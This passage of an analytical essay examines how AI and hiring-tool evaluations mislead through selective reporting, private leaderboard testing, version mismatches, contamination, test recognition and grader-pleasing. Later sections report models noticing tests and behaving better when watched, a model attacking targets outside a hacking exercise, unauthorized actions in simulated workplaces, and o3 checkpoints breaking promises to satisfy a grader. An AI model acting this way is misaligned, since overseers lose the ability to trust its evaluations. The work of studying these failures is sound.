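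The changelog at least records the revision. OpenAI (2026) also keeps a changelog, where it noted in September that it had updated some of Astra's alignment tests and added the new results. New York employers who overwrite last year's bias audit leave no record of the change.

### Weaker promises about what happens next

A threshold is useful only if crossing it has consequences. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early policies set conditions for halting development if a company couldn't manage the risks. In July 2026, news outlets reported on a review that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their promises to pause. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) called it a "third-party review".

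The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, the highest grade in that category, which includes dangerous-capability evaluations. The reviewers complained that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

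Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let anyone download and inspect their models. Four of the nine companies, including Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey. These are good reasons to be careful with the grades, but they matter less for the finding about promises to pause, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

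Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several cases found by the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models. When OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for hacking in February 2026, critics said its framework required safeguards against misaligned behavior. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

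Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause that same month. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in to it, but such pressure creates a dilemma for any developer that tests its own models. A strict promise gives its staff a reason to find nothing. They can report a dangerous capability more freely under a weaker promise because the report will have fewer consequences.

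In September 2026, six of the companies signed a new voluntary accord at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Gallagher's warning also applies here. An auditor who checks a company only against rules the company wrote can find that it followed them even if the rules demand very little.

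## Selective reporting and how much it distorts the evidence

A vendor that can keep bad results private may mislead readers with a true result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose half of all hiring tools are fair, and a bias test passes 90% of the fair tools and 30% of the biased ones. Out of 200 tools, 90 fair ones and 30 biased ones would pass. If the vendor ran only one test and would have published the result either way, a pass raises the probability that its tool is fair from 50% to 90 ÷ 120, or 75%.

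Suppose instead that each vendor can test up to three times in private and publish only a pass. A fair tool fails all three tests only once in a thousand (0.1³), so 99.9% of fair tools get a pass. A biased tool fails all three 34.3% of the time (0.7³), so 65.7% of biased tools also get one. A published pass then raises the probability that a tool is fair to only 0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.657), or 60%. With up to ten private tests, 97% of biased tools would get a pass, and the probability would be 51%.

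These figures assume that each try uses a fresh sample of applicants, since rerunning the same test on the same records would usually produce the same result. Readers would learn much more if the vendor ran all three tests and published every result.

| Passes in three tests | How often a fair tool gets this | How often a biased tool gets this | Probability that the tool is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
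| 3 | 72.9% | 2.7% | 96% |
| 2 | 24.3% | 18.9% | 56% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 44.1% | 6% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 34.3% | 0.3% |

A vendor in any of the first three rows can truthfully advertise that its tool passed a bias test.

### What readers can infer from silence

Economic theory suggests that hiding bad results shouldn't work. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it at no cost. The sellers can stay silent but can't lie. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If buyers assume that silent sellers are average, at 50, every seller above 50 will prove its quality. The remaining silent sellers now average 25, so buyers lower their estimate, and the sellers above 25 prove their quality too. This continues until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain by speaking, so buyers should assume that a silent seller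 has the lowest possible quality.

Ronald Dye replied in 1985 that the argument fails if some companies have no evidence to disclose and outsiders can't tell which ones. Suppose only 20% of sellers in the same example have tested their product. Most silent sellers then have no result to disclose, so buyers rate silent sellers close to average, and a seller with a poor result does better by staying silent. Buyers' estimate settles at about 47, and every tested seller below that stays silent. Even if 90% of sellers had tested, the estimate would settle at 24 instead of falling to zero.

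The bias test gives a similar result. If all 200 vendors tested once and hid their failures, 10 fair tools and 70 biased ones would have no report, so a tool without a report would have a 12.5% probability of being fair. If 80% of vendors never tested, whatever the quality of their tools, the tools without a report would include 160 untested ones, half of them fair, plus the 2 fair and 14 biased ones that failed. The probability would then be 82 ÷ 176, or 47%. In this second case, a vendor whose tool failed would lower the probability from 50% to 12.5% by publishing the result, but only to 47% by withholding it.

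Readers of New York's bias audits and readers of AI model reports both face Dye's problem. A missing audit may only mean that the law never covered the employer, and a missing test score may also have an innocent explanation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers of leading models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report scores on MMLU and MATH-500, two older tests on which the best models now score close to the maximum. It warns that developers may also omit a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues complain that the largest developers disclose very little in recent reports about whether they ran other tests and left them out.

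### The best of many noisy scores

Most AI tests give a score instead of a pass or fail, and every score contains some luck. A different set of questions or judges would produce a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of these differences. A developer that tests several equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score has picked the luckiest version.

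| Equally good versions tested | Average overstatement, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

These are the expected values of the highest of several independent, normally distributed errors. Most of the gain comes from the first few tries. The usual 95% margin of error extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score and should miss the true value one time in 20. Around the best of 27 scores, it would miss about half the time.

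Real versions usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Suppose true quality and luck each contribute a standard deviation of 10 points to the versions' scores. The best of 27 would then score about 28 points above the average version, and about half of that lead would reflect better quality. If the developer tested the winner again on fresh questions, its lead would shrink to about 14 points on average.

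In dangerous-capability evaluations, a developer that wants to call its model safe benefits from low scores rather than high ones. Publishing the lowest of 27 equally valid results would understate the danger by two standard errors. The highest result would be closer to what readers need, because an attacker would also look for the set-up that works best.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a public leaderboard of AI models. Visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates competitors' strength from who beat whom. A model that scores 100 points higher than another would beat it about 64% of the time. Developers can enter unreleased models under false names and receive the scores privately.

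*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) covers about two million LMArena contests between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It reports 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Including the site's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. The researchers identified the owners mainly by asking the anonymous models which company had made them, a method that TechCrunch noted is not foolproof. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but LMArena itself confirms that companies test models before release. Its *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 such tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

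The scores of Meta's 27 versions remain private, so outsiders can't check whether Meta chose the highest-scoring one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has provided better evidence of selection. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which he said that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

To measure how much private testing could raise a company's score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four models from other companies or laboratories could fit between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

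Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 identical copies would score more than 20 points too high.

The paper's simulations are weaker evidence. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, but about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Testing more versions can't produce a smaller gain unless something else changes. By the table above, the first figure implies a standard deviation in scores of about 65 points, and the second about 27. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and the mismatch supports that objection.

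Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes arrive. An 11-point gain turns an even contest into a 52% chance of winning. Arena's estimate is lower than the 20 points calculated above because random error shrinks as votes accumulate. The estimate also leaves out real differences between versions. Arena thinks developers should exploit those differences, since a good test helps them find their best model. The benefit to the public depends on whether the version that Arena's voters prefer is also better at other work.

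Private testing gives developers data as well as scores. When Singh and colleagues went from one private version to three, the share of Arena's requests they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained a model with different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mix. Arena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a gain on the leaderboard. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate closely with Arena's.

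Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, work at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard and began asking questions when one of its own seemed to appear too rarely. Arena, which was defending its product, said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to any developer, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere since the start of 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew how much private testing the site allowed.

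The site has since changed its rules several times.

- In May 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* introduced a "provisional" label for models whose developers had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes.
- In September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began to mark the score of any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it had enough fresh votes.
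- Under rules dated April 30, 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

New votes reduce the advantage from luck only gradually. If the site pools 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, an 11-point advantage falls to about 7. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to go further by banning the withholding of scores and setting a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Under its more recent rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still allows several private versions, sends their results only to the developer and lets the developer withdraw them. A reader can see that a new model went through anonymous testing, but not how many other versions it beat.

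### Antidepressant trials, where a full record exists

Outsiders rarely have a complete list of AI tests to compare with the published results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for drug trials, because companies must report their trials to it to get a drug approved. In 2008 a team led by the psychiatrist Erick Turner compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published about them. *Reporting bias in medical research* summarizes what they found.

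| | According to the FDA | According to the journals |
|---|---|---|
| Positive trials | 38 | 48 |
| Negative or questionable trials | 36 | 3 |
| Trials with no matching article | | 23 |
| Share of reported trials that were positive | 51% | 94% |

Drug companies published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished and 11 appeared in articles that made them look positive. The drugs' apparent effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

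The trials went missing in different ways. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that only nine of the 74 were completely unpublished, while 23 appeared solely in articles that combined several trials. For most of those 23, no article gave the trial's own result on the question it had set out to answer. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which covers 105 trials, describes how articles presented ten negative trials as positive. The articles omitted unfavorable outcomes or swapped a trial's main outcome for a secondary one, and nobody could have detected the swaps without the FDA's files.

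Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022). Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of negative trials for the older drugs. They exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 on a standardized scale, half the 0.10 found for the older drugs. The newer drugs did beat placebo in the FDA's files, by 0.24 on the same scale, so selective reporting had exaggerated a real effect. But for one of the four drugs, vilazodone, journals published both positive trials and none of the five negative ones.

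In the years between the two groups of drugs, medical journals began to require companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law required them to report the results. The timing suggests that the rules helped, but there were only 30 newer trials, and they were also about three times as large as the older ones.

### Suspected selection in New York's bias audits

Antidepressants show how much selection can distort a published record, but not how much selection happens in AI. Evidence from New York suggests that some does. *Null Compliance* counted nine impact ratios below 0.8 among the 386 it collected, so about 98% were at or above the threshold, though its text says 96%. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law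 and then declined to post the audit.

One employer took down a report that had ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer may have had an innocent reason, such as no longer using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when the *Null Compliance* researchers asked. They say their data are consistent with selective publication but can't prove it. The larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues also supports caution about inferring selective publication, since about half of its audits contained a low ratio, so many employers evidently do publish unflattering figures.

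The auditors' testimony is good evidence that some employers withheld audits. It doesn't show how many did so or whether the withheld results were worse, and estimating the distortion would require knowing both. Employers who overwrite last year's audit make the missing record even harder to reconstruct.

### What developers report and what outsiders test

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored how much detail each source gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the test properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

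The comparison exaggerates the difference between outside studies and developers' reports. The researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, such as bias, so the studies they collected had tested that subject. They included a developer's report because it accompanied a model, and scored it 0 on any subject it never mentioned. The study also graded detail rather than quality and left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons. Some of its many authors had worked on models or evaluations that it covers.

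Tracking developers' reporting over time avoids the problem of comparing two kinds of document. Their average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.0 in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias also declined, though less steadily, and partly recovered in the last quarter. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

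Ten interviews with people at developers help explain why. One interviewee said that companies now find the environment awkward to discuss and "just don't report anything" for fear of looking bad. Another said that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. These are admissions of selective reporting, although the speakers were anonymous and one was describing companies in general. Only developers know how much computing power and electricity they used, and they have reported it before, so the gap in reporting on environmental costs is hard to attribute to a lack of evidence.

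Other gaps, such as missing privacy results, may exist because the company never ran the test rather than because it hid the result. One interviewee said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The researchers also found few reliable methods that a willing developer could use to evaluate privacy or the treatment of data workers.

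*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary capability scores in a larger database, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where separate organizations had reported on the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 comparisons. The researchers didn't establish who had the higher score or allow for random error, so this is evidence of disagreement but doesn't show that developers inflated their scores. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) points out that independent checks of the leading models tend to arrive weeks or months after release. By then, many readers have already seen the developer's score.

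In the same database, scores that came only from a developer made up 15.1% of the agentic category, which covers models carrying out tasks on their own, but 0.8% of the safety category. Outsiders do much of the testing on published safety benchmarks, but this doesn't extend to dangerous-capability evaluations whose questions and results developers keep private.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against widespread selective reporting. It estimates each model's ability twice, once from nine benchmarks on which a major developer had publicly reported a score and once from ten on which none had. The first estimate should be higher if developers were tuning their models to the tests they advertise or reporting only flattering results. It was higher by the equivalent of two or three months of AI progress, but random splits of the benchmarks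 produced gaps at least that large 22% of the time on average, so the difference could easily be chance.

Google DeepMind funded the study, and two of its five authors ​work there. The method would also miss a company that hid one model's poor score on a popular benchmark, because it counts a benchmark as reported once any major developer has published a score on it. It would miss a company that published the best of 27 tries too, unless the practice was common enough to raise the whole group's scores. The result makes large, general inflation of capability scores less likely, but it is weak evidence about what an individual developer left out of a particular report.

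### Registering tests in advance

In medicine, the main remedy for hidden results is registration. Before a test starts, the tester files a dated plan with someone else, naming the version, the tests, the number of attempts and the result that would count as a failure. Readers can later compare the plan with the report to see whether anything is missing. In Carro and colleagues' protocol, the tester sets the goals, design and plan, registers them, and then records and justifies any departure from them.

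Registration answers Dye's objection, because readers can then know that evidence ought to exist. In the hiring example, a missing report lowers the probability of fairness to 12.5% if the vendor registered a test and had time to finish it, but only to 47% if the vendor is unknown. A vendor with a bad result then gains nothing by hiding it. Registration also makes it harder to swap the main outcome after seeing the data, as the antidepressant makers did.

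AI developers can cheat on registration more easily than drug companies can. A drug trial takes hundreds of patients and many months, so running one in secret first is expensive. A developer can run a benchmark overnight, look at the score and register the test the next morning. Cryptographic commitments can prove that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that nobody had already tried it. Registration is more convincing when the test can't be run beforehand. For instance, an outsider could hold the questions, or a vendor could register an audit of next year's applicants.

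A fixed plan also has drawbacks. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* cautions that registering a study doesn't guarantee that it measures the right thing, and that choosing the type of statistical model in advance can be needlessly restrictive. Testers of a new AI model may also discover a danger that the plan didn't cover. They should be free to investigate it and publish the result, with a note that the test was unplanned.

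So far, hardly anyone registers plans for AI tests. The *Evaluation Cards* database has a field for a link to a registered plan, and Reuel and colleagues found it empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some plans may exist without being linked there, but medical researchers can look up their field's study plans in a public registry.

### Publishing every run

Another remedy is to publish all the results, as Singh and colleagues want Arena to do. A reader who sees all three of a vendor's results can tell a tool that is probably fair from one that almost certainly isn't. Publishing only the number of attempts would also help, because a reader who knows that the vendor had three tries can correct 75% to 60%.

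If a large developer is to report "every run", the term needs a definition, because its staff constantly test unfinished versions of a model, and many of those runs contain bugs or only check the software. A workable rule might cover every completed run of a named test on any version that the company considered releasing. The report could give the number of runs, along with the highest, lowest and average scores. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, readers should look first at the highest score.

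Compulsory publication can also discourage testing. If a failed bias test might become evidence in a lawsuit, a vendor's lawyers may advise it not to run one, which would put the vendor among the 80% in the example that stay silent. Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for developers that report in good faith. That protection would have to be narrow, since a vendor that knowingly keeps selling a biased tool shouldn't escape liability by disclosing the bias.

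A third approach lets the vendor test as many versions as it likes in private, but requires it to submit its choice to a fresh test and publish the result either way. In the hiring example, a tool that passed within three private tries has a 60% chance of being fair. Passing the fresh test would raise that to 82%, and failing would lower it to 18%. Arena applies the same principle when it waits for fresh votes, although its scores may still include the old ones. The fresh test must be run only once, so somebody other than the vendor should run it.

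## When the tested system differs from the one in use

Having an outsider run a fresh test once prevents lucky results from repeated tries, but the result applies only to the system tested. Customers may be using a different version, or the same version with different safeguards. The model may have seen the questions during training, or it may have recognized that it was being tested. Even without deceit, any of these can produce a good result that doesn't reflect how the system behaves in use, just as evaluation gaming does. A party that knows an audit's method may also pass it without behaving well elsewhere.

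### A different version or configuration

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so outsiders may have to test a checkpoint, a saved version from one point in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety lab Apollo Research had three days to test a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. That version may be close enough to the released one, but only OpenAI can compare the two. Updates after release cause the same problem. A New York bias audit can be almost a year old when an applicant reads the summary, and the vendor may have retrained the tool since.

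A system's settings can matter as much as its version. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and opportunities to do damage, such as making an unapproved purchase. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, did something harmful or unauthorized in 18.8% of tasks without the default user instructions, which tell the model when to stop and ask for approval, and in 8.0% with them. For Astra, the rates were 3.4% without those instructions and 3.0% with them. The higher rates are the relevant ones for a business that builds its own product without the default instructions.

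Some mismatches are plain mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Two days after publishing its report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures that used the name "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It had also misstated which effort setting (how much work the model puts into a task) gave Fable its best result on one test.

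An evaluator can catch many such errors by recording the version, date and settings of every run, then repeating a fixed set of questions on the product that customers use. But the developer still supplies both the version label and the written confirmation that Arena requires. Proving a model's identity takes technical methods.

### Safeguards on or off

A model that refuses a question about viruses gets no marks for it, so its score can look like that of a model that doesn't know the answer. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore argued that developers should test with and without safeguards and report both results. The authors work at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. They set out what each combination would mean:

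| | The model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capabilities found | Probably safe, even for anyone to download | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before the next model |
| Dangerous capabilities found | May be safe as an online service if nobody can steal or retrain it | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

The researchers illustrated this with four models that developers have long since replaced. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% right, so a test of knowledge alone would not have distinguished them. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with 50%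 of these, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10–15%.

GPT-4o's rate is based on only 39 requests, so its margin of error is about 16 points either way, but the gap between GPT-4o and the other models is too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o also wrote the requests, which may have affected how it responded to them. The researchers' conclusion that GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any deployment depends on treating 60% accuracy as dangerous, a limit that their summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), calls arbitrary. With a limit of 80%, all four models might have been suitable for release.

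One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument that its model is safe. If a model can't help make a weapon, it hardly matters whether it refuses to try. Bowen and colleagues answer that testing safeguards on a harmless model shows whether the safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one. This supports running the test but is a weak reason to delay releasing the harmless model. They also acknowledge that a copy without safeguards creates its own security risk.

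At the time, Anthropic reported only on versions that seldom refused, Google reported only on models with safeguards, and OpenAI reported both kinds of test for o1. OpenAI's report on Astra shows how much the choice can still matter. One biology test has 60 questions and an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal or partial answer as correct. The two scores differ by 16 questions, and Astra would have reached the threshold by getting ten of them right. It got 38 of the other 44 right, so it probably could have done so unless the 16 were much harder. On the other three biology tests at this level, the adjustment did not move the score across the threshold.

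For biology tests at the higher, Critical level, OpenAI reports results from a "helpful-only" version that is meant not to refuse. In a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, that version scored 0.35 and the ordinary model 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60, so removing refusals doesn't guarantee a higher score. OpenAI made the cautious choice and reported the higher score.

An outsider who tests only Anthropic's Fable, which is Mythos with stronger safeguards, may be measuring the safeguards rather than the model. Evaluators can spot the problem by counting refusals separately from wrong answers, but that won't reveal a safeguard that quietly makes answers worse, like the one Anthropic at first hid from people building AI models.

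### Test material in the training data

Contamination can happen without intent, because developers take much of their training text from the internet, where test questions and answers also end up. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a test without having seen the answers, but its training data contained the answers to a fifth of the test. It would get that fifth right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 68%. Such a leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is if the test measures dangerous capabilities, but can make it look safer than it is if the test measures refusals.

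One check is to write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score drops. With 100 old questions and 100 new ones, a drop of eight points is about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 1,000 of each, the same drop would be more than three standard errors. Judging whether the new questions are as difficult as the old ones is harder than calculating the standard error.

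OpenAI built some of Astra's alignment tests after training had finished. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model past its safeguards, came from an attacking program that had supplied no training data. OpenAI also left well-studied mutations out of the protein test. Contamination can remain a concern despite such precautions. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve math problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes without writing out any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned, however, that contamination might have inflated Astra's figure.

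Outsiders can't search the training data themselves, so unless new questions expose a leak, they depend on disclosures like those that Simula compared.

### Tests that a model recognizes

Artificial tests contain clues, such as an invented company or a task that seems deliberately impossible, and a model can detect them without being trained to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability, known as evaluation awareness, in 12 models. It used 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which came from tests. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random record of each kind, the model rates the test as more test-like 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's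 older ones.

The scores depend on how researchers ask. Questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another, and using a fixed set lowered some scores by up to 0.08. In one experiment, all the judges found sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, so the mix of sessions can change the ranking. A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, or act on that suspicion.

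Developers and outside evaluators therefore also look for evaluation awareness that arises unprompted. The table gives recent figures from OpenAI's report on Astra, Forkast's account of an earlier OpenAI report, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2.

| What the tester counted | Newer model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
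| Apollo Research's tests of Astra: samples whose written reasoning mentions being tested | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum effort | GPT-5.5: 27.7% |
| Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol: samples that mention being tested | GPT-5.6 Sol: 16% | A GPT-5.5 checkpoint: 43% |
| Anthropic's audits: transcripts where internal signs of awareness are linked to a choice the model made | Mythos 5.2: 43% | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |
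| OpenAI's simulated coding work: tasks where the reasoning shows awareness | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8%; the real sessions behind the simulation: 0.76% |

The rows measure different things, so comparing Astra's 41.1% with Mythos 5.2's 43% would be meaningless. Even Apollo's two figures for GPT-5.5 are 15 points apart. A low rate of mentions isn't necessarily reassuring, because a model may notice a test without writing that down. Li and colleagues point out that models that don't reason in writing before they answer mention tests less than 1% of the time, but these models don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of being tested.

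Readers need to know how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, an Apollo Research talk, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing this awareness increased a model's covert harmful behavior and that adding it reduced the behavior. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this effect for Mythos 5.2, in either direction. OpenAI made a partial check in simulated coding work, where its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehavior 53% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced awareness. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although unvoiced awareness still could.

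Apollo said that the low rates of misbehavior it found in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often mentioned being tested and there was so little time. Ivanov notes that Apollo had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 after receiving early checkpoints in January.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises with simulated internet access. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and it often considered whether the environment was fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is fake, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. But the institute points out that, in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described real environments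 as simulated before acting.

### Models that favor their grader

Good test results would also be misleading if a model had learned to do whatever earns a high score. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

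In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model follows what it believes a grader rewards or what it believes its developer wants. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

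| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Another experiment suggests that it had not simply become more responsive to any new document. The researchers planted beliefs about trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The models' tendency to side with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership rose during training. The results changed comparatively little when the documents put other authorities in conflict with one another.

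The same method gave the expected result for models that the researchers had trained to please a particular authority. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The percentages come from unfinished checkpoints of a 2025 model, so they don't describe any product. The tasks all involved coding, the trend varied between tests, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that something else in the documents favored one side. Still, they show that ordinary training for capability can produce this tendency without anyone intending it. A high alignment score is weak evidence of how a model with this tendency will behave when no grader is present, and training the model to stop failing a test may only teach it what that test rewards.

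### Checking a system in use

Outsiders can test the product that customers use and compare the result with the developer's. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests in 500 trials, and outsiders find 94% in 500 trials of their own. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.98 × 0.02 / 500 + 0.94 × 0.06 / 500) ≈ 0.0123

The gap of 0.04 is about 3.2 standard errors. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large roughly once in 800 comparisons. The difference also matters in practice, because the model answered 30 dangerous requests instead of 10. With only 50 trials on each side, the same percentages would be about one standard error apart, too close to distinguish from chance.

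The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the outsiders sent 50 requests ten times each and usually got the same response to all ten copies of a request, they have little more information than 50 trials would give. They should also disclose how many comparisons they made, because someone who checks 20 topics and publishes the largest gap has about a 2.5% chance of finding one this size by luck.

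Even a real difference doesn't prove that the developer tested another model.

| Other possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The outsiders used harder requests | Run both sets of requests on both systems |
| The two sides defined "refusal" differently | Have one grader score all 1,000 responses |
| The product treats some users differently | Repeat the test from several accounts |
| The developer updated the product between the tests | Compare dates and rerun the older version |
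| The model recognized one test more easily | Rewrite the requests to resemble real use and look for a change |

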